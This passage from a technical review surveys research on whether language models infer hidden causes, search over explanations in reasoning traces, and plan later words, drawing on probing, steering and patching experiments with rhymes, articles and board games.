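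The networks did fairly well on the held-out combinations. Their error there was about ten times their overall error, but still far below a random baseline's. In the held-out context, the log-odds matched λ after one effect but fell short of 2λ after two agreeing effects.

The networks reach these values without adding up log-odds internally. Attention roughly averages the vectors for the two symbols, with weights that depend only on position. Averaging two positive effects gives a positive effect no stronger than either one alone, and two conflicting effects cancel out. At this stage, the network therefore represents which way the evidence points but not how much evidence there is.

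The strength comes mostly from LayerNorm, a standard operation that rescales the activations to a fixed size just before the output. The vectors also encode which variable each symbol belongs to, and averaging two variables cancels part of this information. This shortens the overall vector, so rescaling it magnifies the evidence. In the held-out context, the vector shrank only 67% as much as in the others, which explains why the log-odds were too low.

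To check that the networks use this representation, Mohammadpour and Franke added fixed amounts to the activations along the direction of the evidence. If the direction represents a belief about the cause, then after a single effect this should change the prediction of the other effect as well as that of the cause. With P standing for the probability of being positive, Bayes' rule requires:

2P(other effect) − 1 = (2p − 1) × (2P(cause) − 1)

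When p is 0.8, for example, raising the probability of a positive cause from 0.80 to 0.94 should raise the probability of a positive second effect from 0.68 to 0.76. The two predictions changed together in this way, and they followed the expected relationship most closely in the context with the strongest link between cause and effects.

This is abduction, but the network does it by averaging two vectors and rescaling the result. The generalisation is also narrow, because all three contexts have the same structure, there are never more than two effects, and the network has already seen every symbol of the held-out context, including the cause. An author's aim, in contrast, may never appear in the text. Mohammadpour and Franke caution that their results don't transfer directly to large models. They also point out that the data don't fully determine the causal structure. The probabilities could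 be exactly the same if one of the "effects" produced the "cause", which then produced the other effect.

### Several causes and counterfactuals

Real text has many hidden causes at once. Shai and colleagues trained transformers on several independent hidden Markov models together and found a separate belief state for each, in nearly perpendicular directions of the residual stream (described in Jerpelea, 2026, *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*). *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends this to two processes that respond to each other. By the end of training, a linear probe could read the belief states of both almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.992.

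Separate belief states are enough when the posterior factorises, as it did for server faults that each had their own symptoms. They wouldn't be enough if a full disk and faulty memory could each explain the same crash. These experiments didn't test such a case.

*Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction* (Butkus and Kriegeskorte, 2025) studied counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened if something had been different. Suppose Y always equals 2X plus some unobserved noise, and we observe X = 1 and Y = 3. The noise must have been 1, so if X had been 0, Y would have been 1. Inferring the noise means inferring a hidden cause, although in a linear system like this it takes only subtraction.

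Butkus and Kriegeskorte trained a transformer on data about many linear systems. For some of these systems, the training data included the results of interventions but no counterfactuals. The network could still answer counterfactual questions about them, so it must have combined what it had learned about each system with a general method for answering such questions. The researchers could also read the causal model from the network's activations, and changing it there changed the answers in predictable ways. The network seems to represent the causal relations themselves and a method for using them, but the results don't show that it considers alternative causal models.

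### Larger models and more natural text

To test belief states on something closer to real text, Jerpelea had the language model Gemma-2-2B write 400,000 short documents while pushing its activations in one of eight directions at each token. The direction, which was the hidden cause, lasted about 20 tokens on average before switching to one of its two neighbours on an imaginary ring. A separate transformer with 110 million parameters learned to predict the resulting text.

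A probe on this transformer identified the current direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer with full access to the writing process and 12.5% for random guessing. The full belief state was harder to read, with an R² of 0.49. A control model trained on text where the direction could jump to any of the other seven reached 0.41 on the same documents, so most of the first model's score came from recognising the effects of each direction in the recent text. The remaining 0.08 probably reflects what the first model had learned about the ring, because the two models did equally well before the first switch in a document, when knowing the ring can't help.

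Two other studies gave pretrained language models long sequences from hidden Markov models, which the language models had to learn from the context. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six models with up to 9 billion parameters on sequences of 20,000 letters. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear probes could read the belief states from the activations with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and process. For most processes in two of the four families, the next-token probabilities couldn't account for the probes' accuracy.

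Balcells and colleagues also replaced the belief state at the last ten positions with one from a different sequence. The models' predictions shifted to match the new belief state, mainly when the change was in the last third of the layers. Inserting a random belief state had no such effect. But every belief state implies particular next-token probabilities, so it is unclear whether the models use its other information for later predictions.

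In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked which algorithm produces such predictions. They compared 12 language models with several known methods on 75 hidden Markov models. One of the methods, the Baum–Welch algorithm, comes fairly close to a search over explanations, since it repeatedly revises an estimate of the whole process to fit the observations better. It was the only method they could confidently rule out, because it predicted well from short sequences while the language models improved gradually.

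Dai and colleagues then altered the activations of the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to see which method's intermediate results most influenced the model's predictions. Those of a method that predicts from a short window of recent tokens, such as the last four, had more influence than those of a method that updates a belief state recursively. They concluded that language models don't carry out optimal step-by-step inference, even where using a longer history would lower the loss.

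The two studies' results are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Balcells and colleagues found that their main model, Qwen3.5-9B, was typically about as accurate as a predictor that sees only the last three to five letters, although it did considerably better on some processes. A few recent letters often determine the belief state approximately, so a probe may decode it well even if the model computed it from only a short window. Balcells and colleagues could decode belief states surprisingly well even on sequences where each letter depended at most on the one before. On most processes, the models predicted better than the last letter alone would allow, so they also used earlier letters, but not necessarily the whole history.

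Dai and colleagues also show that an accurate probe isn't enough to establish that a model uses the information the probe reads. In OLMo-2-1B, a probe could read the correct belief state accurately, but replacing the activations with those from another sequence didn't change the predictions as it should have.

### Players, users and patients

Researchers have also looked for hidden causes of the kind that matter in ordinary text. In the chess models described in the first section, Karvonen found that probes could tell weak players from strong ones using only the model's activations on the moves so far. Adding a "skill" direction to the activations raised a model's win rate by a factor of up to 2.6 in games that began with random moves. A random opening looks like weak play, so the model may have been continuing as a weak player would until the added direction raised its estimate of the player's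 skill.

Chen, Wu and colleagues found something similar for users of a chatbot in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024). Probes on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model could read its estimates of a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the conversation, and changing these estimates changed its answers. Other researchers have since trained probes to detect whether a model represents its input as a test. A learned mapping that adds up small cues would be enough to produce the results in both the chess model and the chatbot. Nobody has shown that either model compares alternative complete descriptions of the player or user.

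The case that most resembles a person considering explanations comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). In the prompt, a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and mildly raised liver enzymes. Claude 3.5 Haiku has to name one more symptom for a doctor to ask about, and it answers "visual disturbances". This is a typical sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that fits the other symptoms, but neither the prompt nor the answer mentions the condition.

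Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer using features, which are patterns of activation that they could associate with particular concepts. Features for the pregnancy and the symptoms activated features for pre-eclampsia, which in turn activated features for its other signs. Some features for alternative diagnoses, such as gallbladder disease, were also active. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite instead. They conjecture that it had fallen back on another diagnosis, since gallbladder problems can reduce appetite.

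The model had therefore inferred a hidden cause and used it to choose its answer. Unlike the rhyme words that the same researchers found in a model writing verse, a diagnosis is about something already true of the patient. It is less clear whether the model compared diagnoses. A doctor might choose the question that best separates pre-eclampsia from gallbladder disease, which requires considering both. But the model could give the same answer by going from the symptoms to the disease most strongly associated with them, and then to another symptom of that disease. Several diagnoses would be active at once in either case. The researchers also say that their tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

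### Evidence of search

None of these experiments shows a model generating candidate explanations and comparing them within a forward pass. *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) proposes that each layer helps to narrow down the possible final states of the residual stream, but the "competitors" it describes are final states that the researchers recorded from other texts. A recorded state counts as a competitor whenever the network's current state is closer to it than to the network's own final state. That closeness doesn't show that the network evaluated the recorded state as a candidate.

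A belief state can be seen as a list of scored candidates, one for each hidden state, which arguably makes it a borderline case of search in the loose sense introduced earlier. The gradual learning that Dai and colleagues describe, in which a single prediction rule keeps improving, is another borderline case. But the candidates in a belief state are the same for every text from a given process, so the network doesn't have to generate them, and the attention mechanism that Piotrowski and colleagues found adjusts all their probabilities together.

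The lack of evidence for search is also unsurprising, because a network can infer every hidden cause in the toy experiments with a shortcut, such as adding up corrections, averaging two vectors or tracking which outputs have appeared. The experiments hardly test new combinations of causes, such as server faults with overlapping symptoms, where search should help most. They are good evidence that models can infer hidden causes without search, but much weaker evidence about what models do when no shortcut is available.

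## How well do models search over explanations, and over futures, when they reason in writing?

A model can search through more explanations or possible futures in a written chain of thought, or trace, than in one forward pass. Some traces plainly contain a search over explanations. For example, a model taking the web-research test BrowseComp went through known tests to find the one its question came from. Researchers can read traces without probes, so they can count the candidates a model raises and see how far it follows each one. It is harder to find out whether the written comparison determined the answer.

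### Recognising an explanation and producing one

Salimi and colleagues, whose survey divides abduction into generating explanations and selecting among them, also tested 11 models on both stages. In ART, a model chooses the more plausible account of what happened between two events. In e-CARE, it identifies the cause of an everyday event, and in DDXPlus, a patient's disease. True Detective and MuSR consist of mystery stories with a list of possible answers. In AbductionRules and ProofWriter, the model has to supply a missing fact that would make a conclusion follow from given rules. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two sizes of Qwen2.5 and for GPT-5.4. For DDXPlus, an answer counts as correct if the right disease is among the model's top three.

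| Task | Stage | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 72 billion | GPT-5.4 | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART | Selection | 65.8 | 83.6 | 87.2 | 91.4 |
| e-CARE | Selection | 78.6 | 87.0 | 88.0 | 92.0 |
| True Detective | Selection | 21.9 | 27.2 | 42.9 | 47.0 |
| MuSR | Selection | 54.8 | 62.8 | 60.8 | 92.1 |
| DDXPlus | Selection | 70.0 | 93.2 | 98.7 | – |
| DDXPlus | Generation | 32.0 | 51.5 | 63.0 | – |
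| AbductionRules | Generation | 20.0 | 86.8 | 99.6 | – |
| ProofWriter | Generation | 0.0 | 9.7 | 21.5 | – |

Larger models do better on every task, but only slightly on the mystery stories. DDXPlus gives the clearest comparison of the two stages, and all the models did much worse when they had to name the diseases themselves than when they were given a list of candidates. Some of this gap is expected, because the list rules out every other disease.

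Newer models have beaten some of these scores. In *AbductionBench*, Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.8-Flash, on 27 datasets. One model solved 73.3% of the True Detective mysteries, well above the average person's score, though the best human solvers exceed 80%. On ART, several models scored between 92% and 94%. These figures come from only 50 problems per dataset, so differences of a few points mean little.

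The gap between the stages remained. On ART, the eight models averaged 84.5% when choosing an explanation and 38.2% when writing one. But for the writing score, another language model judged how closely each explanation matched a single reference answer. When the survey instead compared GPT-5.4's explanations for ART with ones that people had written, GPT-5.4's won 71.3% of the time. A good explanation can therefore get no credit because it differs from the reference answer.

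### When writing out the reasoning helps

The survey asked for direct answers, so it provides little evidence about written search. *AbductionBench* ran most of its tasks both with and without a written chain of thought, and the results were mixed. Writing helped most when the explanation required a chain of steps to derive. On NeuLR, a set of logic problems, it raised the score of the small model Qwen-3.5-4B from 13.3% to 68.0%. But when GPT-5.6-Luna had to propose mechanisms for findings in materials science, writing lowered its score from 76.7% to 64.7%. This fits the idea that a chain of thought mainly provides extra sequential steps, which logic problems require but open-ended suggestions may not.

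The researchers also had a language model rate the traces of three models on scales from 0 to 1. In traces that led to correct answers, the models compared the candidates more thoroughly than in those that led to wrong answers (0.62 against 0.52) and covered more of the evidence (0.72 against 0.61). Traces that led to wrong answers contained a wider variety of hypotheses (0.70 against 0.59). Raising many candidates was apparently less useful than comparing them thoroughly. Accuracy was highest for short traces and fell as traces grew longer. Both patterns could arise simply because models write more, and try more ideas, when a problem is hard.

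### Hidden rules and changing evidence

*LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026) introduces Elenchos, a test closer to the cases where search should matter most. The model receives the rules of a formal system, such as the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language that computes by rewriting expressions. It also gets access to a second version, which may have altered rules, and must work out what, if anything, has changed. According to *AbductionBench*, the model runs its own tests, then gives a diagnosis using a fixed list of possible changes.

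Frontier and mid-tier models often noticed that a system had changed but struggled to identify the change. Noticing is easier because one unexpected result is enough, while identifying the change requires tests that would come out differently under different explanations. Performance fell substantially when several changes interacted, and models often found only some of them. With 20 possible changes, there are 190 possible pairs, and one change may hide the effect of another. Since the possible changes come from a fixed list, failing to think of the right one probably isn't the main problem. Allowing more reasoning brought only modest gains, a finding that Steiglechner and colleagues consider preliminary.

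Models also seem slow to revise an explanation. In one AbductionBench task, a model must identify the group behind a cyberattack as it receives 15 to 25 pieces of evidence over four to six turns. In 78.5% of 400 trials, the model named the same group every time. It went from a wrong first answer to a correct final one in only seven trials. Gevers and Daelemans, in *Do You Get the Hint?*, report a similar weakness in the word-guessing board game Concept. Models had trouble correcting their first guesses as more clues arrived, and none succeeded more than 40% of the time, compared with over 90% for people.

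The cyberattack result is weaker evidence about written search than it looks. The researchers turned off the models' built-in reasoning for this task, or set it to the minimum where they couldn't turn it off. They also recorded only each model's top candidate, so they would have missed even a large drop in confidence that left the top candidate unchanged. Some models may also have had too little knowledge of the groups for further evidence to help.

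### How deep written lookahead goes

The most detailed evidence on planning comes from a board game. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 models play four-in-a-row against one another. Two players take turns placing pieces on any empty square of a 4 × 9 board, and the first to get four in a line wins. The researchers chose this game because models have probably seen far less of it in training than of chess.

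They then used GPT-5 to turn 9,696 traces from 14 of the models into search trees, which list the first moves each model considered, the replies it expected, its answers to those replies, and so on. To check the method, a person transcribed 140 traces by hand. GPT-5 reproduced the whole tree exactly in 75% of cases, and its mistakes were mostly small. The hand-transcribed traces contained an average of 5.7 first moves, but only 1.3 replies and 1.2 moves beyond that.

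The models' average maximum depth ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 moves, counting both players. Earlier research estimated human depth in this game at four to six moves, but inferred this from people's choices, so the comparison is rough. Models that considered more first moves won more games. Once the researchers accounted for this, depth made no detectable difference, although a small effect would be hard to detect with so few models.

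Chen and colleagues also tested whether the deeper parts of the tree affected the choice. They scored each position with a formula h, which counts features such as three pieces in a row. Suppose the position right after move A scores 5 and the position after move B scores 3, but the opponent's best replies would reduce these scores to −2 and 2. A player who uses the lookahead will prefer B, while a myopic player, who ignores it, will prefer A. A single formula covers both, and everything in between:

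V(move) = (1 − γ) × h(position after the move) + γ × V(opponent's best reply)

In the example, A ranks higher unless γ is greater than one third. When Chen and colleagues fitted γ to the models' moves, it was close to zero for every model they could fit. In turns where only one of the myopic and full-lookahead versions predicted correctly, the myopic version was right 1,236 times and the full-lookahead version 512 times. Earlier research had found the opposite for human players.

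One weakness of this comparison is that traces rarely cover every reply. The formula scores a move with no written replies by the position right after it. Only the scores of the moves the model examined most closely include the opponent's best answer, so the lookahead version can mark those moves down.

In a second test that avoids the problem, Chen and colleagues deleted parts of the reasoning traces of three models and had each model choose its move again. Deleting the final statement of the decision changed the move at most 2.1% of the time. When they also deleted everything about the chosen move, the three models changed their choice 32.0%, 38.8% and 60.2% of the time. When they instead deleted the longest discussion of a rejected move, the choice changed at most 1.2% of the time. Restoring only the paragraphs about the chosen move and its immediate consequences lowered the rate of changes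 to between 2.5% and 4.5%. Also restoring the deeper lookahead lowered it by at most another 2.1 percentage points.

The written reasoning therefore does affect the choice, though the deeper lookahead in it seems to add little. But a restored paragraph might include the verdict that a move wins, which the model may have reached through the lookahead that the researchers deleted. The test shows how much of the reasoning a model needs to repeat its choice, which may be less than it needed to make that choice.

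Chen and colleagues suggest several reasons why models might ignore their own lookahead. Transformers may be bad at carrying values back up a tree that is scattered over a long text, or they may have learned simpler rules, such as responding to obvious threats. Ignoring distant positions could also be sensible, because a model that predicts each move correctly 80% of the time will get four moves in a row right only 41% of the time.

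The 27 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current models, which are considerably stronger. The 27 included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, but the researchers could not extract trees from such proprietary models because the developers release only summaries of the models' reasoning.

### What a model foresees of its own reasoning

Another way to study planning is to measure how much a model's activations reveal about reasoning it hasn't written yet. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answer, the next few tokens and the total length of the reasoning. They used 12 tasks and two models, Qwen3-32B and a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained on the tasks with reinforcement learning.

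One task was to decide whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list. Without written reasoning, the models did little better than guessing. When the trained model counted in writing, the probe's accuracy stayed near 50% until the last count and then rose above 90%, so the answer seems to have come from the written steps. On easier questions, the probes found an early signal of the answer, but Xu and colleagues report that this signal was less accurate than the model's answer when asked to reply without reasoning. The probes were also worse at predicting tokens further ahead, and they could not reliably predict how long the reasoning would be.

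Xu and colleagues conclude that models plan only a short way ahead, but this may be the wrong description for the counting task. Someone counting digits has no decisions to make and can't know the answer before the end, so a lack of foresight doesn't show a failure to plan. A task with several possible routes to a goal would be a better test, since a planner should know something about the route before starting. Both models are also much smaller than the leading ones.

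### Comparing the two kinds of search

In four-in-a-row, models that considered more options won more often, but in AbductionBench, failed traces contained more varied hypotheses than successful ones. The tasks themselves may explain this difference. A player who overlooks a square may miss an immediate threat, so it helps to check many moves, even briefly. An explanation has to fit all the evidence at once, so a model that considers many explanations only briefly may end up with several that each fit part of it.

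In explanation, the closest equivalent to depth in planning is working out what else would be true if a hypothesis were correct, and then checking. Elenchos requires this, particularly when changes interact, and models do badly there. In both explanation and planning, models seem better at listing candidates than at following up on what each one implies.

We know less about whether the comparison affects which explanation a model chooses, because AbductionBench reports only which features of a trace correlate with correct answers. Researchers could adapt the deletion test by removing a model's discussion of a rival diagnosis, or of the symptom that ruled it out, and seeing whether the final diagnosis changes.

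Without such tests, a trace is uncertain evidence of how a model reached its answer. On an easy question, the model may favour an answer before it starts writing and then use the written reasoning only to justify it. A model may also write out long variations because people who analyse games do so, even if it makes little use of them. If the developer releases only a summary, the decisive step may be missing. Writing is clearly necessary for the counting task, because the same models can't do it otherwise. For a medical diagnosis or a mystery story, a model may be able to recognise the answer directly, and a careful written comparison could look the same whether or not it affected the answer.

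## Do the findings of hidden planning show planning, or inference from the context?

A model can also prepare for a later word without writing anything about it. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. If it reliably writes "an", something inside it probably already depends on the word "accountant". The model may have picked "accountant" as a target and written "an" to lead up to it, or it may have inferred that the sentence is about an accountant and predicted "an" because people write "an" before that word. Since 2025, researchers have found representations of later words in many models, and have mostly described them as planning.

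### Reading a later word and changing it

The weakest evidence for planning is that a probe can read a later word from a model's activations. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) points out that when a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict many future tokens, although continuing the sequence takes no planning.

They therefore define latent planning by two conditions. First, the model must internally represent a word or concept that comes after the next token, and this representation must cause the model to produce it. They call this forward planning. Second, the same representation must cause the model to write earlier words that suit the target, which they call backward planning. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", for example, a representation of Austin might be active as early as "Texas", and removing it might stop the model from writing "Austin".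 That would satisfy only the first condition, because a model can predict "is" without representing the capital.

In one experiment, Hanna and Ameisen gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduces a new animal. Before the models wrote anything, a probe could often predict which of four common animals they would introduce. In Llama-3-8B it scored between 0.6 and 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But when Hanna and Ameisen replaced all the activations at the last token of the prompt with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal, the models switched to that animal less than 10% of the time and usually kept the original one. The words before the animal, as in "a small, curious fox", would also suit many animals equally well. However, the models could still use the rest of the prompt, so they may have worked out the same animal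 again from there.

Both conditions are about what a representation does, so a target the model has chosen would satisfy them, but so would an inference about what the author will say. To separate these, researchers would have to change the evidence about the author without changing the target, and vice versa.

### The starving rabbit

The best-known evidence for hidden planning comes from the 2025 Anthropic study that also traced the diagnosis of pre-eclampsia. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The second line had to rhyme with the first and make sense after it. The researchers had expected the model to write word by word without much forethought.

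Instead, they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before the first word of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". This changed the middle of the line as well as the ending. In the original line, the "rabbit" features had activated features for comparisons, which led to the words "like a".

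The researchers also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, the model would normally have written about the peaceful night, but with "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

These results satisfy both conditions. The model also seems to be pursuing a target, because "green" doesn't rhyme with "light" and few poets would have chosen it. But the injected feature might instead act as false evidence that the line ends in "green", in which case later layers only have to predict how such a line would begin.

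The study covered a few examples in one proprietary model, which outside researchers can't examine. Several groups have since run similar experiments on open models.

### The article before the noun

Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models on 458 descriptions of professions and objects. About three-quarters of the answers need "a", so a model can do well by always writing "a", whatever the noun. Models with 1.7 billion parameters or fewer did this. Accuracy on the answers that need "an" rose at 4 and 8 billion parameters and passed 80% at 14 billion.

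In the 14-billion-parameter model, the description activates features for "accountant", which in turn activate other features that promote "an". Switching off the features for the noun made "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying these features by five made "an" much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Neither change had much effect on answers that need "a", presumably because the models write "a" by default.

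One simpler explanation for these results is that the features for "accountant" might promote "an" directly, just because the two words often occur together. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen boosted the features for the noun while holding all other features fixed. The effect mostly disappeared, so the features in between matter. Another possibility is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word. They reply that models do something similar with verbs. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the larger models write "is 1", and it is hard to see "is 1 dog" as a single word.

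Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, report implicit planning in all 23 open models they tested, which ranged from 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered the models by adding a fixed vector to the activations as each model ran. To get the vector, they took the average activations for questions whose answer is "a whale", for example, and subtracted the average for questions whose answer is "an elephant". When they added this vector at the end of an elephant question, the models wrote "whale" more often. They also wrote "a" more often and "an" less often.

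The two studies disagree less about articles than their main findings suggest. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether models choose correctly between "a" and "an" without steering, while Maar and colleagues tested whether steering changes how often models write each one. A small model can have a link from noun to article that steering reveals, but that is usually too weak to overcome the model's tendency to write "a".

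Maar and colleagues also considered whether a model might choose the verb without representing the number, which they call improvisation. They asked Gemma3-27B how many keys are left if there were 7 and 4 were lost. It normally answers "Now there are 3". When they steered it towards "1", it wrote "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When they wrote "is" into the prompt without steering, it never answered "1", so on this question the steering must have changed the number as well as the verb.

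The question about the keys was unusual. Across all the questions, steering from 3 to 1 changed the number only 9% of the time. Steering from 1 to 3 changed the verb 53% of the time and never changed the number. If a single representation controlled both words, they should have changed together more often.

### Rhymes in open models

Maar and colleagues tested rhyming with 1,050 opening lines from ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ight". Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all 23 models. It also changed the words before the rhyme. In one couplet, the first line ends in "wing", and Gemma2-9B normally completed the second as "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

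To test whether the earlier words in a couplet's second line prepare for its rhyme, researchers deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in that word again. In every model, the new word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance. When the models had written the second line while being steered toward a different rhyme, the word they filled in matched that rhyme at similar rates.

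Hanna and Ameisen found less evidence of planning in Qwen-3. Its larger models rhymed at least half the time, but when they began the second line, they seemed to represent little about how it would end. Near the end of that line, certain features caused the model to attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve its sound. When the researchers replaced the features for the sound at the end of the first line with those for another sound, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time.

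They then compared a second line written normally with one written while steering the model towards a new rhyme. They removed the last word of each line and had the model finish both under the same steering. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the steered line seemed to prepare for that rhyme no better than the normal one.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) examines where in the text a model keeps information about the rhyme, using probes trained to predict the last word of the second line. In the largest Qwen3, Llama-3 and Gemma-3 models, the probes did clearly better at the line break than at the first word after it. Ordinary text showed no such pattern, and probes looking eight tokens ahead in it did about as well as guessing from word frequencies.

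Next, Ma and Rui used activation patching, which replaces an activation with the corresponding one from another run. For example, they took a line ending in "a sudden sense of fright" and inserted activations from a run where the line ended in "fear" instead. If the model then completes the couplet with "someone would appear", the inserted activations have changed the rhyme. The table shows how often this happened when they replaced the activations in all layers at one position.

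| Model | Replaced at the rhyme word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B uses what it stores at the line break. In its early layers, the rhyme depends on the activations at the rhyme word. Around layer 30, it starts to depend on those at the line break instead, and replacing them in a single layer redirected up to 63% of the completions. The 95% confidence interval is wide (48% to 78%) because the experiment used only five pairs of prompts that varied a lot. Ma and Rui traced most of this effect to five attention heads that copy information from the rhyme word to the line break.

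The other models all keep drawing on the rhyme word itself as they generate the second line. Ma and Rui suggest that a probe could still succeed at the line break in these models, because attention may carry information about the sound there even if nothing later uses it.

### Why the rhyme studies disagree

The studies agree more closely when we compare interventions at the same position. Maar and colleagues base their claim about all 23 models on steering at the last word of the first line. At the line break, steering had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2-9B and Gemma3-27B. This matches Ma and Rui's finding in Gemma-3-27B and their negative results for Qwen3 and Llama-3. Hanna and Ameisen studied only Qwen-3, so they had no model in which the line break is known to matter. Size alone doesn't explain why the models differ, since Llama-3.1-70B is much larger than either Gemma model.

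The choice of position also affects what a result can show. If we replace "brick" with "pain" in the first line, any model that can rhyme will end the second line differently, whether it plans or not. Steering the activations at "brick" towards "-ain" does nearly the same thing inside the network. It changes the model's evidence about the first line, so it can't show by itself that the model had already chosen an ending. The line break has no sound of its own, so an effect from steering there shows at least that the model has carried information forward.

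The model's internal state may still carry only the sound of the first line. Maar and colleagues tried to steer models towards either "night" or "light", which belong to the same rhyme family. This changed a word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2-9B and 50 in Gemma3-27B, a smaller effect than steering towards a different family. A stored sound limits how the next line can end, but it is also a fact about text the model has already read. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers found features for particular words, which is better evidence that the model represented something more specific than a rhyme.

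The disagreement about backward planning seems to come mostly from differences between the tests. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model towards the new rhyme while it chose the last word, which may have hidden a small contribution from the earlier words. Maar and colleagues removed both the steering and the first line, which makes a small contribution easier to see. But their test requires only a little preparation, and ending a line with "in the" before "night" might be enough to pass it.

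Hanna and Ameisen did find some short-range preparation of this kind. In larger Qwen-3 models, features for a particular word such as "night" sometimes became active shortly before the word. Boosting them in the middle of an ordinary story could lead the model to write the whole phrase "in the night". But even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of the steered texts contained the word, changed the preceding words to fit it and stayed coherent. Both studies are consistent with models preparing for a rhyme over the last few words of a line rather than from its start.

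Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, first reported that the Anthropic result replicated in two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. A correction in July 2026 explains that the intervention worked at the last token of the prompt and had no effect at the line break. In one example, the prompt stopped just before the rhyme word, and injecting a feature for "around" at the last token raised the probability of "around" from almost zero to 0.46. Since "around" would be the next word, this doesn't satisfy even the first condition for latent planning.

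### Two readings of "an accountant"

Suppose that after "Someone who handles financial records is", a model gives "accountant" a probability of 0.7, "auditor" 0.1 and "bookkeeper" 0.2. To predict the article, it should add up the probabilities of the nouns that take "an":

P(an | context) = Σ P(noun | context) × P(an | noun) = 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8

This is the rule for averaging over explanations, where the hidden cause is the noun the author has in mind. On this reading, that noun causes both "an" and "accountant", as one disease can cause two symptoms. The model writes "an" because the sentence is probably about an accountant or an auditor, and later it writes "accountant" for the same reason. On the planning reading, the model selects "accountant" in advance and writes "an" so that "accountant" can follow.

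Both readings predict the circuit that Hanna and Ameisen found, in which the description activates "accountant" and "accountant" promotes "an". Both also predict the effect of switching "accountant" off. The experiment with dogs rules out the idea of one long word, but it doesn't rule out a common cause, because the fact that one dog is left accounts for both "is" and "1".

Several details fit inference slightly better. Hanna and Ameisen note that the features for "accountant" seem to just represent the word, and aren't specific to situations where the model is about to say it. In Spanish, the article depends on the noun's gender, but the features they found respond to the noun in English, which has no grammatical gender. The models seem to have identified the octopus without fully using the fact that "pulpo" is masculine. They were much worse at Spanish articles, and changing these features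 had little effect.

The pretrained versions of Qwen-3 with at least 1.7 billion parameters also chose "an" correctly somewhat more often than the instruction-tuned versions. Training on finished text is therefore enough to produce the behaviour, even though this training doesn't depend on the consequences of the model's word choices. This means we can't take the behaviour as a sign that the model selects words for their effects, although it remains unsettled how the trained network computes the article.

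A model planning in the ordinary sense might also compare what could follow "a" with what could follow "an". Nothing in the circuit looks like this comparison. The circuit goes directly from noun to article, apparently by a learned association. The missing comparison is only weak evidence against planning, since an experienced traveller can also go straight from a destination to the right platform without comparing the alternatives.

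### What happens after the wrong word

Hanna and Ameisen also made the models continue from the wrong article. In the best cases, the models still wrote the intended noun 30 to 40% of the time, producing phrases such as "a accountant". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the models sometimes plan so strongly for a word that they write it even when it conflicts with the article.

A predictor might do the same. Suppose the description makes "accountant" 95% likely and "bookkeeper" 5% likely, and authors use the wrong article 1% of the time. After "a", the probability of "accountant" should be:

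(0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.16

If authors use the wrong article 10% of the time, the result is 0.68. So an intended noun can still follow the wrong article without any commitment to it, if it was much more likely than the alternatives beforehand. The test also counts only answers where the noun immediately follows the article. A person who has written "a" while thinking of an accountant could continue with "chartered accountant", and so could a model, whether it was pursuing a target or predicting what that person would write.

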